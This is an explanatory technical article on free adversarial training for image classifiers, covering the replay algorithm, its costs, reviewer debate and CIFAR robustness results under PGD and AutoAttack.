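# Free adversarial training: replaying minibatches and reusing one backward pass

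## Why training against attacks was expensive before 2019

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered an image slightly to fool it. The trainer attacks the network throughout training and has it learn from the attacked images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced free adversarial training as a faster version of this method. Adversarial training was by then one of the few defences that had survived serious attempts to break it, but it was slow. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, estimated that a robust network took 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one, because of the way the attacks work.

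### One backward pass, two gradients

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, written θ. It gives an image x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y. The trainer runs a small group of images (a minibatch) through the classifier to compute the loss (the forward pass), then works back through the layers with the chain rule to find how the loss would change with each weight (the backward pass). It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and one run through the whole training set is an epoch.

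The backward pass can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as well as the weights, because pixels feed into the first layer much as weights do and the chain rule applies to both. The image gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss, which is useful to an attacker but not in ordinary training. Computing either gradient takes a forward-backward pass through the whole network, and researchers measure the computation needed for adversarial training in these passes.

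### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would see the same thing, but that the classifier gets wrong. Most of this literature limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit, called the perturbation budget ε, is given in units of 1/255 because digital images usually store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels. Work on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, usually uses ε = 8, while work on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, has used values from 2 to 16. The budget is a convenience for benchmarking, and Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) acknowledged in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that realistic attackers would probably use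 attacks that such a limit describes poorly.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. If the score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the sign of its weight moves the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the change in score grows with n, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 inputs. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem.

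A non-targeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to make the network predict a class the attacker picked beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) therefore pointed out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a network that resists only targeted attacks has a weaker defence than one that also resists non-targeted attacks.

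### The min-max objective, FGSM and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal of adversarial training as a problem with two players:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on an image with a perturbation within the budget. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

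Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer uses the best perturbation δ that an attack can find with a practical amount of computation. The trainer then holds δ fixed and makes an ordinary weight update on x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions if δ maximizes the loss. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their training runs.

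The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss as a straight line around x. On a straight line the best move is to push every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient at each step; PGD-K is the attack with K steps.

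$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\right)\right)$$

If a step changes a pixel by more than the budget ε, clipping reduces the change to ε. With ε = 8 and α = 2, an unchanged pixel reaches the limit after four steps in one direction and stays there until its gradient changes sign. The targeted form of either attack replaces y with the chosen class and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class.

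PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. Because the loss has many peaks, an attacker can restart PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients.

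### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack perturbs them within a given budget. It is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it, so it means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. At ε = 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

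PGD can make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to two of its usual components, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classifiers). Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it moves the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the network looks robust. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein got a far more accurate estimate of robustness just by dividing the scores by a constant before attacking.

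Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network, so vanishing gradients cannot affect it. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. The leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) launched with *RobustBench* adopted it and soon listed more than 120 models.

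*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) concludes that the default AutoAttack test is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors caught nearly all of its images at ε = 8. That bears on whether such an attack would go unnoticed in practice, but it doesn't make the robust accuracy figures wrong as worst cases. Shafahi and colleagues wrote before AutoAttack existed and tested mainly with PGD at up to 100 steps, so their figures are looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than AutoAttack would give.

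### What K steps cost

Training against PGD-K goes as follows for every minibatch:

1. Pick a starting perturbation for each image.
2. Run a forward-backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels, take a step and clip. Do this K times.
3. Run one more forward-backward pass on the finished images to get the gradient for the weights, and update them.

Training against a K-step attack takes K + 1 passes for each weight update, where ordinary training takes one. The weights do not change during the first K passes. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) gives the same count and puts the usual number of steps at 5 to 20, which means 6 to 21 times as many passes as ordinary training. Other researchers often leave out the final pass and describe the increase in computation as K-fold.

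Mądry and colleagues had trained their network on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, with seven steps of size 2. Shafahi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes for this 7-step training, nearly four days on a single Titan X graphics card (GPU), against 780 minutes for ordinary training. This is 6.9 times as long, slightly less than the 8 times predicted by counting passes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, reported 80 hours for the same kind of run and complained that such long training times had slowed research because nobody could try out new ideas quickly.

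### Why not train on FGSM?

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to set K to one. Training on FGSM examples takes two passes per update, so it only doubles the computation. It was also the earlier method. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Tests by other researchers showed that networks trained this way could still be fooled by attacks with more than one step. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on 50 machines, replacing half of each minibatch with one-step targeted adversarial examples. The classifier's accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and 73.9% against one-step attacks at ε = 16. Against a multi-step attack at the same ε, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network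 with no defence.

They also found an effect they called label leaking, in which networks trained on FGSM examples could score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. They explained this by saying that a single step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the network learns to infer the label from that change. Mądry and colleagues reported the same kind of overfitting at large budgets, where their FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. They judged FGSM less harshly at small budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to land near where PGD would.

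Attempts to fix one-step training had not helped much. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) used one-step examples from other networks, and also studied taking a random step before the gradient step. Kannan and colleagues later found that an ImageNet model trained with the ensemble method had 1.3% accuracy under a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights. By 2019 it was widely accepted that one-step training failed, and Shafahi and colleagues repeated this view. A year later, Wong and colleagues showed that it was partly wrong by using a different random start, though their version could still collapse suddenly, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

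### ImageNet before April 2019

Anyone who wanted a robust ImageNet model had to train with many attack steps, and even that did not always work. Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on multi-step examples. Kannan and colleagues tried again in 2018 with attacks of up to 10 steps at ε = 16, using 53 workers (three of them spares) with one P100 GPU each. Training took about six days, and the resulting network kept 3.9% accuracy under white-box attack.

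Kannan and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for a second network, 27.9% against a 10-step PGD attack. Their training penalized differences between the scores for a clean image and its attacked version. When Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the publicly released models, accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

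Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, got further by using more computation. They trained against 30-step attacks at ε = 16 on 128 V100 GPUs, with 4,096 images in each minibatch. Training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and about 52 for a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 run used about 6,700 GPU-hours, or nine months on a single GPU. The model kept 39.2% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack, and 42.6% with added layers that filter noise out of its internal features. The length of the attack makes these results much more believable than the earlier ones. The plain ResNet-152 was 62.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

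All of these ImageNet efforts used targeted attacks for training and for their main results. Kannan and colleagues chose them because a non-targeted attack can succeed by making the classifier confuse two very similar dog breeds, which is hardly a serious error. As far as Shafahi and colleagues knew, nobody had yet trained an ImageNet classifier to withstand non-targeted attacks, which would be a stronger result.

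## The 2019 algorithm and its use of one backward pass

Training against a K-step attack leaves a gradient unused on every backward pass. Each of the K attack passes could also produce a gradient for the weights, but the trainer can't use it because the weights stay fixed until the attack ends. The final pass, which updates the weights, could also produce a gradient for the pixels, but by then the attack is over. Shafahi and colleagues designed free adversarial training to use both gradients from every pass. This requires the trainer to repeat each minibatch, shorten the run to offset the repeats, and decide what to do with the perturbation when new images arrive.

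### What the second gradient costs

Suppose the network's first layer multiplies the perturbed image by a matrix of weights W, so that its output is z = W(x + δ), and write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,(x+\delta)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g$$

Both formulas need g, which the backward pass computes by going through every later layer. Ordinary training uses g only for the weight gradient. Computing the pixel gradient as well takes one more multiplication, in one layer out of dozens. The pixel gradient is also the gradient for δ, because the network receives only the sum x + δ. Shafahi and colleagues call this double use of a backward pass "recycling" the gradient.

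The backward pass computes the pixel gradient and the weight gradient together, so the weight gradient is for the image as it was before the attack step. If training then moves to the next minibatch, the step is wasted, because the network never trains on the updated image. An attack with several steps needs several passes over the same image, which the algorithm was meant to avoid.

### Why descent-ascent does not fit directly

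Optimizers have a standard method for two-player problems, gradient descent-ascent. Both players take a gradient step at the same time, each against the other's current position, so one pass per round is enough. It suits problems where each player has a single set of variables that improves a little in every round. The weights are like that, but the perturbations in adversarial training are not. For a training set of n images the objective is

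$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The maximum is inside the sum, so each image has its own δ to maximize over. Plain descent-ascent on CIFAR-10 would have to store 50,000 perturbations and update each by one step per epoch. With 128 images in a minibatch, the weights would change about 390 times between updates to any one perturbation. On ImageNet, the stored perturbations would contain roughly 190 billion numbers. Random cropping, which most image training uses, would also misalign a stored perturbation with the pixels it was made for.

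The problem goes away if all the images share one perturbation. A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools a classifier on most images, whichever one the attacker adds it to. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues had published *Universal Adversarial Training*, on making networks resist such perturbations, in 2018. For a shared δ the maximum moves outside the sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

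When all images share one perturbation δ, every minibatch gives a useful gradient for it, so descent-ascent applies without modification and one backward pass can supply the gradients for both δ and the network's weights. Carrying δ from one minibatch to the next is justified because δ is the attacker's only variable. However, a network that resists one shared perturbation can still be fooled by perturbations tailored to each image, which PGD finds.

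Free training can be read as a compromise. It runs the same kind of loop and carries the perturbation over in the same way, but stays on each minibatch long enough for the perturbation to adapt to those particular images. Shafahi and colleagues do not present it this way, and list the 2018 paper only among defences that build on PGD training or use PGD examples during training.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

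The full name of the method is Free-m, where m is the replay count, the number of times in a row the trainer uses each minibatch. The other settings are the budget ε, the learning rate τ and N, the number of epochs that ordinary training would take. The trainer then does the following:

1. Initialize the weights θ and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Plan for N/m epochs instead of N, and draw a minibatch of images x with labels y.
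3. Run x + δ through the network and back once, and keep both the weight gradient, averaged over the minibatch, and the pixel gradient of each image.
4. Move the weights down their gradient: θ ← θ − τ · (weight gradient).
5. Move the perturbation up its gradient by a full-size step, δ ← δ + ε · sign(pixel gradient), and clip it to [−ε, ε].
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the minibatch has had m turns.
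7. Draw the next minibatch and go back to step 3, leaving δ as it is.

The order of steps 4 and 5 doesn't matter, because the trainer has both gradients before either update. The ImageNet code that Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) released updates the perturbation first. Clipping works only because the budget limits each pixel separately. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that any other norm would need a projection instead, meaning a move to the nearest allowed perturbation.

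Dividing the epochs by m keeps the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. The ImageNet code starts from 90 epochs and replays each minibatch four times, so it makes 23 trips through the data (22.5 rounded up). To match, it cuts the learning rate tenfold every 8 trips instead of every 30. A nominal epoch, which takes as much computation as an ordinary epoch, therefore covers only a quarter of the images.

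Step 7 is the warm start. The algorithm keeps a perturbation for each position in the minibatch rather than for each image, so the image in position 17 starts with the perturbation from the previous image in that position. The ImageNet code keeps an array of 256 perturbations, one per position, which it fills with zeros before training and never resets, even between epochs. In the group's CIFAR code, *free_model.py*, which defines the network, also sets up one zero-filled perturbation per position.

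### One pixel through four replays

Suppose that ε = 8 and δ = 0 for a single pixel value, and that its gradient has the signs +, −, −, − over four replays.

| Replay | δ during the pass | Gradient sign | δ after the step | δ after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | + | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | − | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | − | −8 | −8 |
| 4 | −8 | − | −16 | −8 |

The network trains on the values in the second column. The −8 produced by the fourth replay is not used on this image, but becomes the starting perturbation for the next image in that position. Each image is therefore used in m weight updates. The first uses a perturbation left over from another image, and the other m − 1 use a perturbation that has taken at least one step for this image. With m = 8, the perturbation has taken seven steps for the image by the last update, as many as in the attack that Mądry and colleagues trained on.

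PGD with their step size of 2 would have taken the same pixel through 2, 0, −2 and −4. Free training moves in much bigger steps, and every entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or ε, as the table suggests. Shafahi and colleagues do not mention this property, but it follows from their algorithm. Each entry starts at 0, and each step adds ε, subtracts ε or, if the gradient is exactly zero, leaves the entry unchanged. An entry that starts a step at −ε, 0 or ε is therefore at a multiple of ε between −2ε and 2ε after it, and clipping brings −2ε and 2ε back to −ε and ε.

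The public ImageNet code is consistent with this. Its step size and clipping limit are both 4, the noise starts at zero, and each update adds the step to the stored noise and clips the result. The code also limits the sum of image and noise to the range from black to white before the network receives it. This does not alter the stored noise, but it can make the change that reaches the network smaller than ε. For example, a pixel at level 3 with stored noise of −4 becomes 0, a change of −3. The limit also passes back a gradient of zero for any pixel that the noise has pushed out of range, so that pixel's noise stays fixed for the rest of the minibatch's replays.

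If gradient signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, in the long run a third of the entries would be at each of the three values, so a third of the pixels would be unperturbed at any moment. Real gradient signs are more consistent. An entry whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge of the budget in one step from zero or two from the opposite edge.

### Where free training departs from PGD training

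PGD training computes all K attack steps against the same network, whereas free training updates the weights after every step. By the fifth replay of a minibatch, δ has accumulated four steps, each computed against a different earlier version of the network. Danskin's theorem requires δ to maximize the loss for the current weights. Free training departs further from this condition than PGD training does, because even its newest step was computed before the latest weight update.

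When a NeurIPS reviewer asked why the method works, Shafahi and colleagues measured how much the stale gradients matter and gave the result in their published reply. At each replay, they compared the sign of the pixel gradient carried over from the previous replay with the sign of the current one. The update uses only the sign, and after three replays the two signs were almost identical, which suggests that stale gradients do little harm late in a minibatch. The researchers conceded that the first replay only coarsely approximates true adversarial training. When m is small, this coarse part is a large share of the whole run.

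Free training also updates the weights on every intermediate image, not just the finished one. Some of these images carry a perturbation left over from another image, and they account for half of all weight updates with m = 2 and one in eight with m = 8. The network therefore trains on a mixture of weak and strong attacks, whereas PGD training uses only the strongest image found in K steps.

It is unclear whether updating the weights and the perturbation together is a weakness. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) compares the two training methods mathematically. Its bounds indicate that simultaneous updates may lead to a smaller generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test images.

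### Counting the passes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a minibatch size of 128 gives 391 minibatches per epoch and about 80,000 over 205 epochs. This length is realistic, since Wong and colleagues say the free CIFAR-10 runs took over 200 epochs. The counts below are calculated from the algorithms.

| | Ordinary training | Free-8 | 7-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatches drawn | 80,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
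| Weight updates | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Forward-backward passes | 80,000 | 80,000 | 640,000 |

Free-8 and 7-step PGD training both use eight passes per minibatch drawn. PGD training updates the weights once in those eight passes, while free training updates them eight times. The whole saving comes from this difference, because free training can stop after drawing an eighth as many minibatches. A free training run takes about as much computation as ordinary training at any replay count, whereas each extra PGD step adds 80,000 passes.

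Replay makes the training data less varied. With m = 8, each image appears in about 26 minibatches instead of 205, and each minibatch is used eight times in a row. The ImageNet code randomly crops and flips images as it loads them, so every replay of a minibatch also uses the same crops and flips. Shafahi and colleagues worried that the network might forget a class if the most useful images of that class all fell into the first few minibatches, since it would then go most of an epoch without seeing them. To test this, they trained ordinary, undefended networks with replay on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell sharply for large m, but even at m = 16 these networks were more accurate on clean images than networks trained with 7-step PGD.

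There is also an upper limit on m. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that raising m adds no computation, but a reviewer replied that this holds only while m is smaller than the number of epochs. With m = 205, the run above would show the network each image 205 times in a row and then never again. The reviewer expected such a run to converge badly and asked to see its results.

### The reviewers' doubt about the warm start

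The carried-over perturbation was the least supported part of the algorithm. Carrying it over makes sense for universal perturbations, but free training adds a pattern made for one image, perhaps a truck, to a different one, perhaps a frog. Another of the three reviewers of Shafahi and colleagues' paper wrote that the idea was "not particularly founded" and that the paper neither justified it nor included an experiment without it. The reviewer asked what happens with no warm start, how far the final attack moves from its starting point, and whether the method was drifting towards a universal perturbation.

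The reply in the author feedback considered m = 2, the smallest useful case. If the trainer resets δ to zero for each new minibatch, the first replay trains on clean images and the second on FGSM images, one full step away from clean. Apart from the slightly outdated weights, this is the mixture of clean and FGSM images that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014, and it fails in the same way. The resulting network classified 3.72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with about a third for the published Free-2 network, which uses the warm start. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that still exist. They also reported that FGSM with a random first step was enough to break the network.

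With the warm start, the first replay computes its gradient at the image plus a partly random perturbation. "Adversarial Training for Free!" also reports, without figures, that giving δ fresh random values before each minibatch's first replay produced about the same robustness as keeping the values left over from the previous minibatch.

Taken together, the two experiments suggest that δ should not start at zero, but that its starting value otherwise matters little. This is some evidence against a drift towards a universal perturbation, because fresh random values would wipe out any pattern built up across minibatches. The reply does not directly address that drift or how far the attack moves, but the step size partly answers the second question. Two steps in the same direction bring a pixel to the same edge of the budget from any of its three possible values, so in a long replay the starting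 point can survive only in pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. With m = 2, the starting point has much less time to disappear.

The reviewer raised the score from 5 to 7 but still asked for tests against stronger attacks and larger budgets. The summary of the reviews described Shafahi and colleagues' reply as "generally satisfying". Wong and colleagues later also saw little reason why a perturbation for one minibatch should suit the next. They guessed that the benefit came just from starting from a nonzero perturbation, which led to the fast single-step training they published in 2020.

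## The CIFAR results and the choice of replay count

Raising the replay count m strengthens the attacks the network trains on, but reduces the number of different minibatches it sees. Shafahi and colleagues tried values from 2 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes. Robust accuracy peaked at m = 8 on both.

The table below gives rough sizes of the two effects in a run as long as 205 ordinary epochs. Its last column relies on a measurement in the NeurIPS reply, which showed that the gradient signs had almost stopped changing after three replays. Updates after the third replay come closest to training on a finished attack.

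| m | Trips through the training data | Share of updates after the third replay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 103 | none |
| 4 | 51 | 25% |
| 8 | 26 | 63% |
| 10 | 21 | 70% |
| 16 | 13 | 81% |

Raising the replay count from 4 to 8 halves the number of passes through the data but more than doubles the share of updates that use a well-developed attack. Going from 8 to 10 cuts the remaining passes by a fifth and adds only about seven percentage points to that share. On this basis, one would expect the gains to run out near 8 or 10 replays.

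### Replay without an attack

Shafahi and colleagues measured the effect of the loss of variety alone by replaying minibatches while training undefended networks. They used a WideResNet 32-10 (a 32-layer network with layers ten times the standard width). Small values of m lowered clean accuracy only slightly. Even at m = 16, it stayed above that of networks trained with 7-step PGD, which reached 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100. The researchers were willing to accept a small loss because they expected any robust network to lose some clean accuracy.

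That comparison sets a low bar. Without replay, ordinary training reached 95.01% on CIFAR-10 and 78.84% on CIFAR-100. Replay at m = 16 could have lowered accuracy by almost 8 points on CIFAR-10, or 19 on CIFAR-100, and the networks would still have beaten the PGD-trained ones. The control also measured only clean accuracy, so it can't show how replay affects robustness, which would require varying m with the attack switched on.

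### CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained the same architecture with free training at ε = 8 and four values of m. They compared these networks with the public PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-100) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.20% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.83% | 40.35% | 800 |
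| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.19% | 785 |
| Free-10 | 83.94% | 45.79% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.29% | 5,418 |

Free-8 was 0.9 points more robust than the PGD-trained network and 1.3 points less accurate on clean images, and it trained in about a seventh of the time. Up to m = 8, each increase in m raised robust accuracy by more than it lowered clean accuracy. Doubling m from 2 to 4 raised robust accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6, and doubling it again raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.9. Both figures fell when m increased from 8 to 10.

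A NeurIPS reviewer asked for error bars, since the method takes little enough compute to run many times. For Free-8, the reply reported a clean accuracy of 85.95 ± 0.14% and a robust accuracy of 46.49 ± 0.19% against PGD-20 with 20 random restarts. The 13-point rise between m = 2 and m = 8 is far larger than this spread. The 0.4-point difference between m = 8 and m = 10 is only about twice the spread, so the CIFAR-10 results alone aren't enough to tell which is better. The lead over PGD training is also less certain than it looks, because the comparison uses a single PGD-trained network.

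### CIFAR-100

Few people had studied robustness on CIFAR-100, so Shafahi and colleagues trained their own PGD networks for comparison, using the code of Mądry and colleagues.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-100) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free-2 | 69.20% | 14.86% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 65.28% | 20.15% | 767 |
| Free-6 | 64.87% | 23.18% | 791 |
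| Free-8 | 62.13% | 25.58% | 780 |
| Free-10 | 59.27% | 24.88% | 776 |
| 2-step PGD | 67.94% | 16.50% | 2,053 |
| 7-step PGD | 59.87% | 22.52% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-100, Free-8 beat 7-step PGD training by 3.1 points of robust accuracy and 2.3 points of clean accuracy. The peak at 8 replays is also a little clearer than on CIFAR-10, since going from 8 to 10 replays lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 points and clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

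*Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) describes m as "more-or-less analogous" to K, the number of steps in PGD training. The two rows for PGD training partly fit that description. Going from 2 steps to 7 raised robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 8, and raising m in free training also trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. But a larger m also reduces the number of fresh minibatches, which extra PGD steps do not, so free training can get worse on both measures when m grows.

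On their project page, Shafahi and colleagues wrote that free training beat conventional adversarial training "by a wide margin" on CIFAR-100. In the first version of the paper, posted in April 2019, they claimed "state-of-the-art robustness" on both CIFAR datasets. In a later version they claimed only "comparable robustness" to PGD training, which better describes free training's 0.9-point lead on CIFAR-10. Later tests at first supported this more cautious claim, but then found free training less robust than PGD training.

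### Checks for gradient masking

All these figures come from gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking could have inflated them. Shafahi and colleagues checked Free-8 for signs of masking.

They first strengthened the attack. On CIFAR-10, Free-8 had 46.82% accuracy against PGD-20, 46.33% against PGD-20 with ten random restarts, and 46.19% against PGD-100. If misleading gradients had been weakening the attack, more steps or restarts would probably have found many more errors.

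They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that Carlini and Wagner had proposed, which works directly on the scores:

$$\max_{\delta} \; -\mathrm{ReLU}\left(z_y(x+\delta) - z_w(x+\delta) + S\right)$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_w is the highest score of any wrong class, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The attack works by narrowing the gap between the two scores, so it avoids the rounding problem that can leave cross-entropy without a gradient. The NeurIPS reply gives a step size of 2 and S = 0, which stops the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image. A reviewer wanted a larger S, but that would only continue the attack after the image already counted as an error. With 100 steps, this attack left Free-8 with 46.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than PGD-100 did.

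As a third check, Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around the first few validation images along two directions in image space. Free-8's loss surface was smooth and flat, like that of the network trained with 7-step PGD. When a reviewer asked to see a non-robust network for comparison, they added a plot for an ordinary one, whose surface was rougher and had large peaks.

Shafahi and colleagues also ran a 50-step attack with a budget of ε = 30, nearly four times the training budget. For both Free-8 and the PGD-trained network, the altered images began to look like the incorrect class the network assigned them. Researchers had already observed this in PGD-trained networks and took it to mean that the gradients pointed toward features a person would recognize. To avoid selecting favorable examples, Shafahi and colleagues showed the last nine images of the validation set.

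A reviewer complained that Shafahi and colleagues had dismissed SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, without running it. They had argued that SPSA does better than PGD only on networks that mask their gradients. In their reply, they said that each SPSA experiment took more than 24 hours and that PGD had been stronger in all the preliminary results.

### What AutoAttack found

The 2019 checks were good evidence against masking severe enough to leave a network with almost no real robustness, but they couldn't rule out an error of a few points. The plots covered a handful of images in two directions each, and the attacks were all non-targeted with a fixed step size. An error of a few points would matter because the lead over PGD training on CIFAR-10 was only 0.9 points.

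In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a free-trained CIFAR-10 network and measured a robust accuracy of 41.47%, compared with the 46.19% reported in the 2019 paper. Mądry and colleagues' network fell less, to 44.04%. Free training had been ahead in 2019 but was now 2.6 points behind.

The results of the separate attacks show where the difference came from:

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
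|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
| 7-step PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Square Attack was much weaker than the three gradient attacks on both networks, which supports the claim that free training doesn't rely on gradient masking. The targeted variant of PGD did the most damage. It tries the nine wrong classes in turn and uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Switching from the cross-entropy variant to this one lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only half a point, but the free-trained network's by two points. The free-trained network seems to have had weak spots near particular wrong classes that the non-targeted cross-entropy attack often missed.

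On CIFAR-100, Free-8's lead over the 7-step PGD network had already shrunk from 3.1 points under PGD-100 to 1.4 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The NeurIPS reply reported 24.4% accuracy for Free-8 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 23.0% for the PGD network. Croce and Hein evaluated two CIFAR-100 networks, but neither was free-trained, so it's unclear whether any of the lead would remain under AutoAttack.

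All these scores have since been surpassed. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the CIFAR-10 network in 33rd place kept 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, though several networks around that rank had trained on extra or synthetic images.

### Later runs on other networks

It is hard to say whether m = 8 is the best choice elsewhere, because later researchers have mostly copied it. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) followed the 2019 recommendation of m = 8 for 25 epochs on three datasets. They trained a WideResNet 34-10 on the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images. They tested the models against PGD-50 with ten restarts at ε = 8.

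| Dataset | Free-8, clean | Free-8, robust | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust | Minutes (Free-8 / PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.87% | 46.13% | 85.27% | 54.10% | 359 / 998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.11% | 25.37% | 61.92% | 26.60% | 363 / 1,014 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.75% | 14.30% | 45.34% | 21.62% | 744 / 2,100 |

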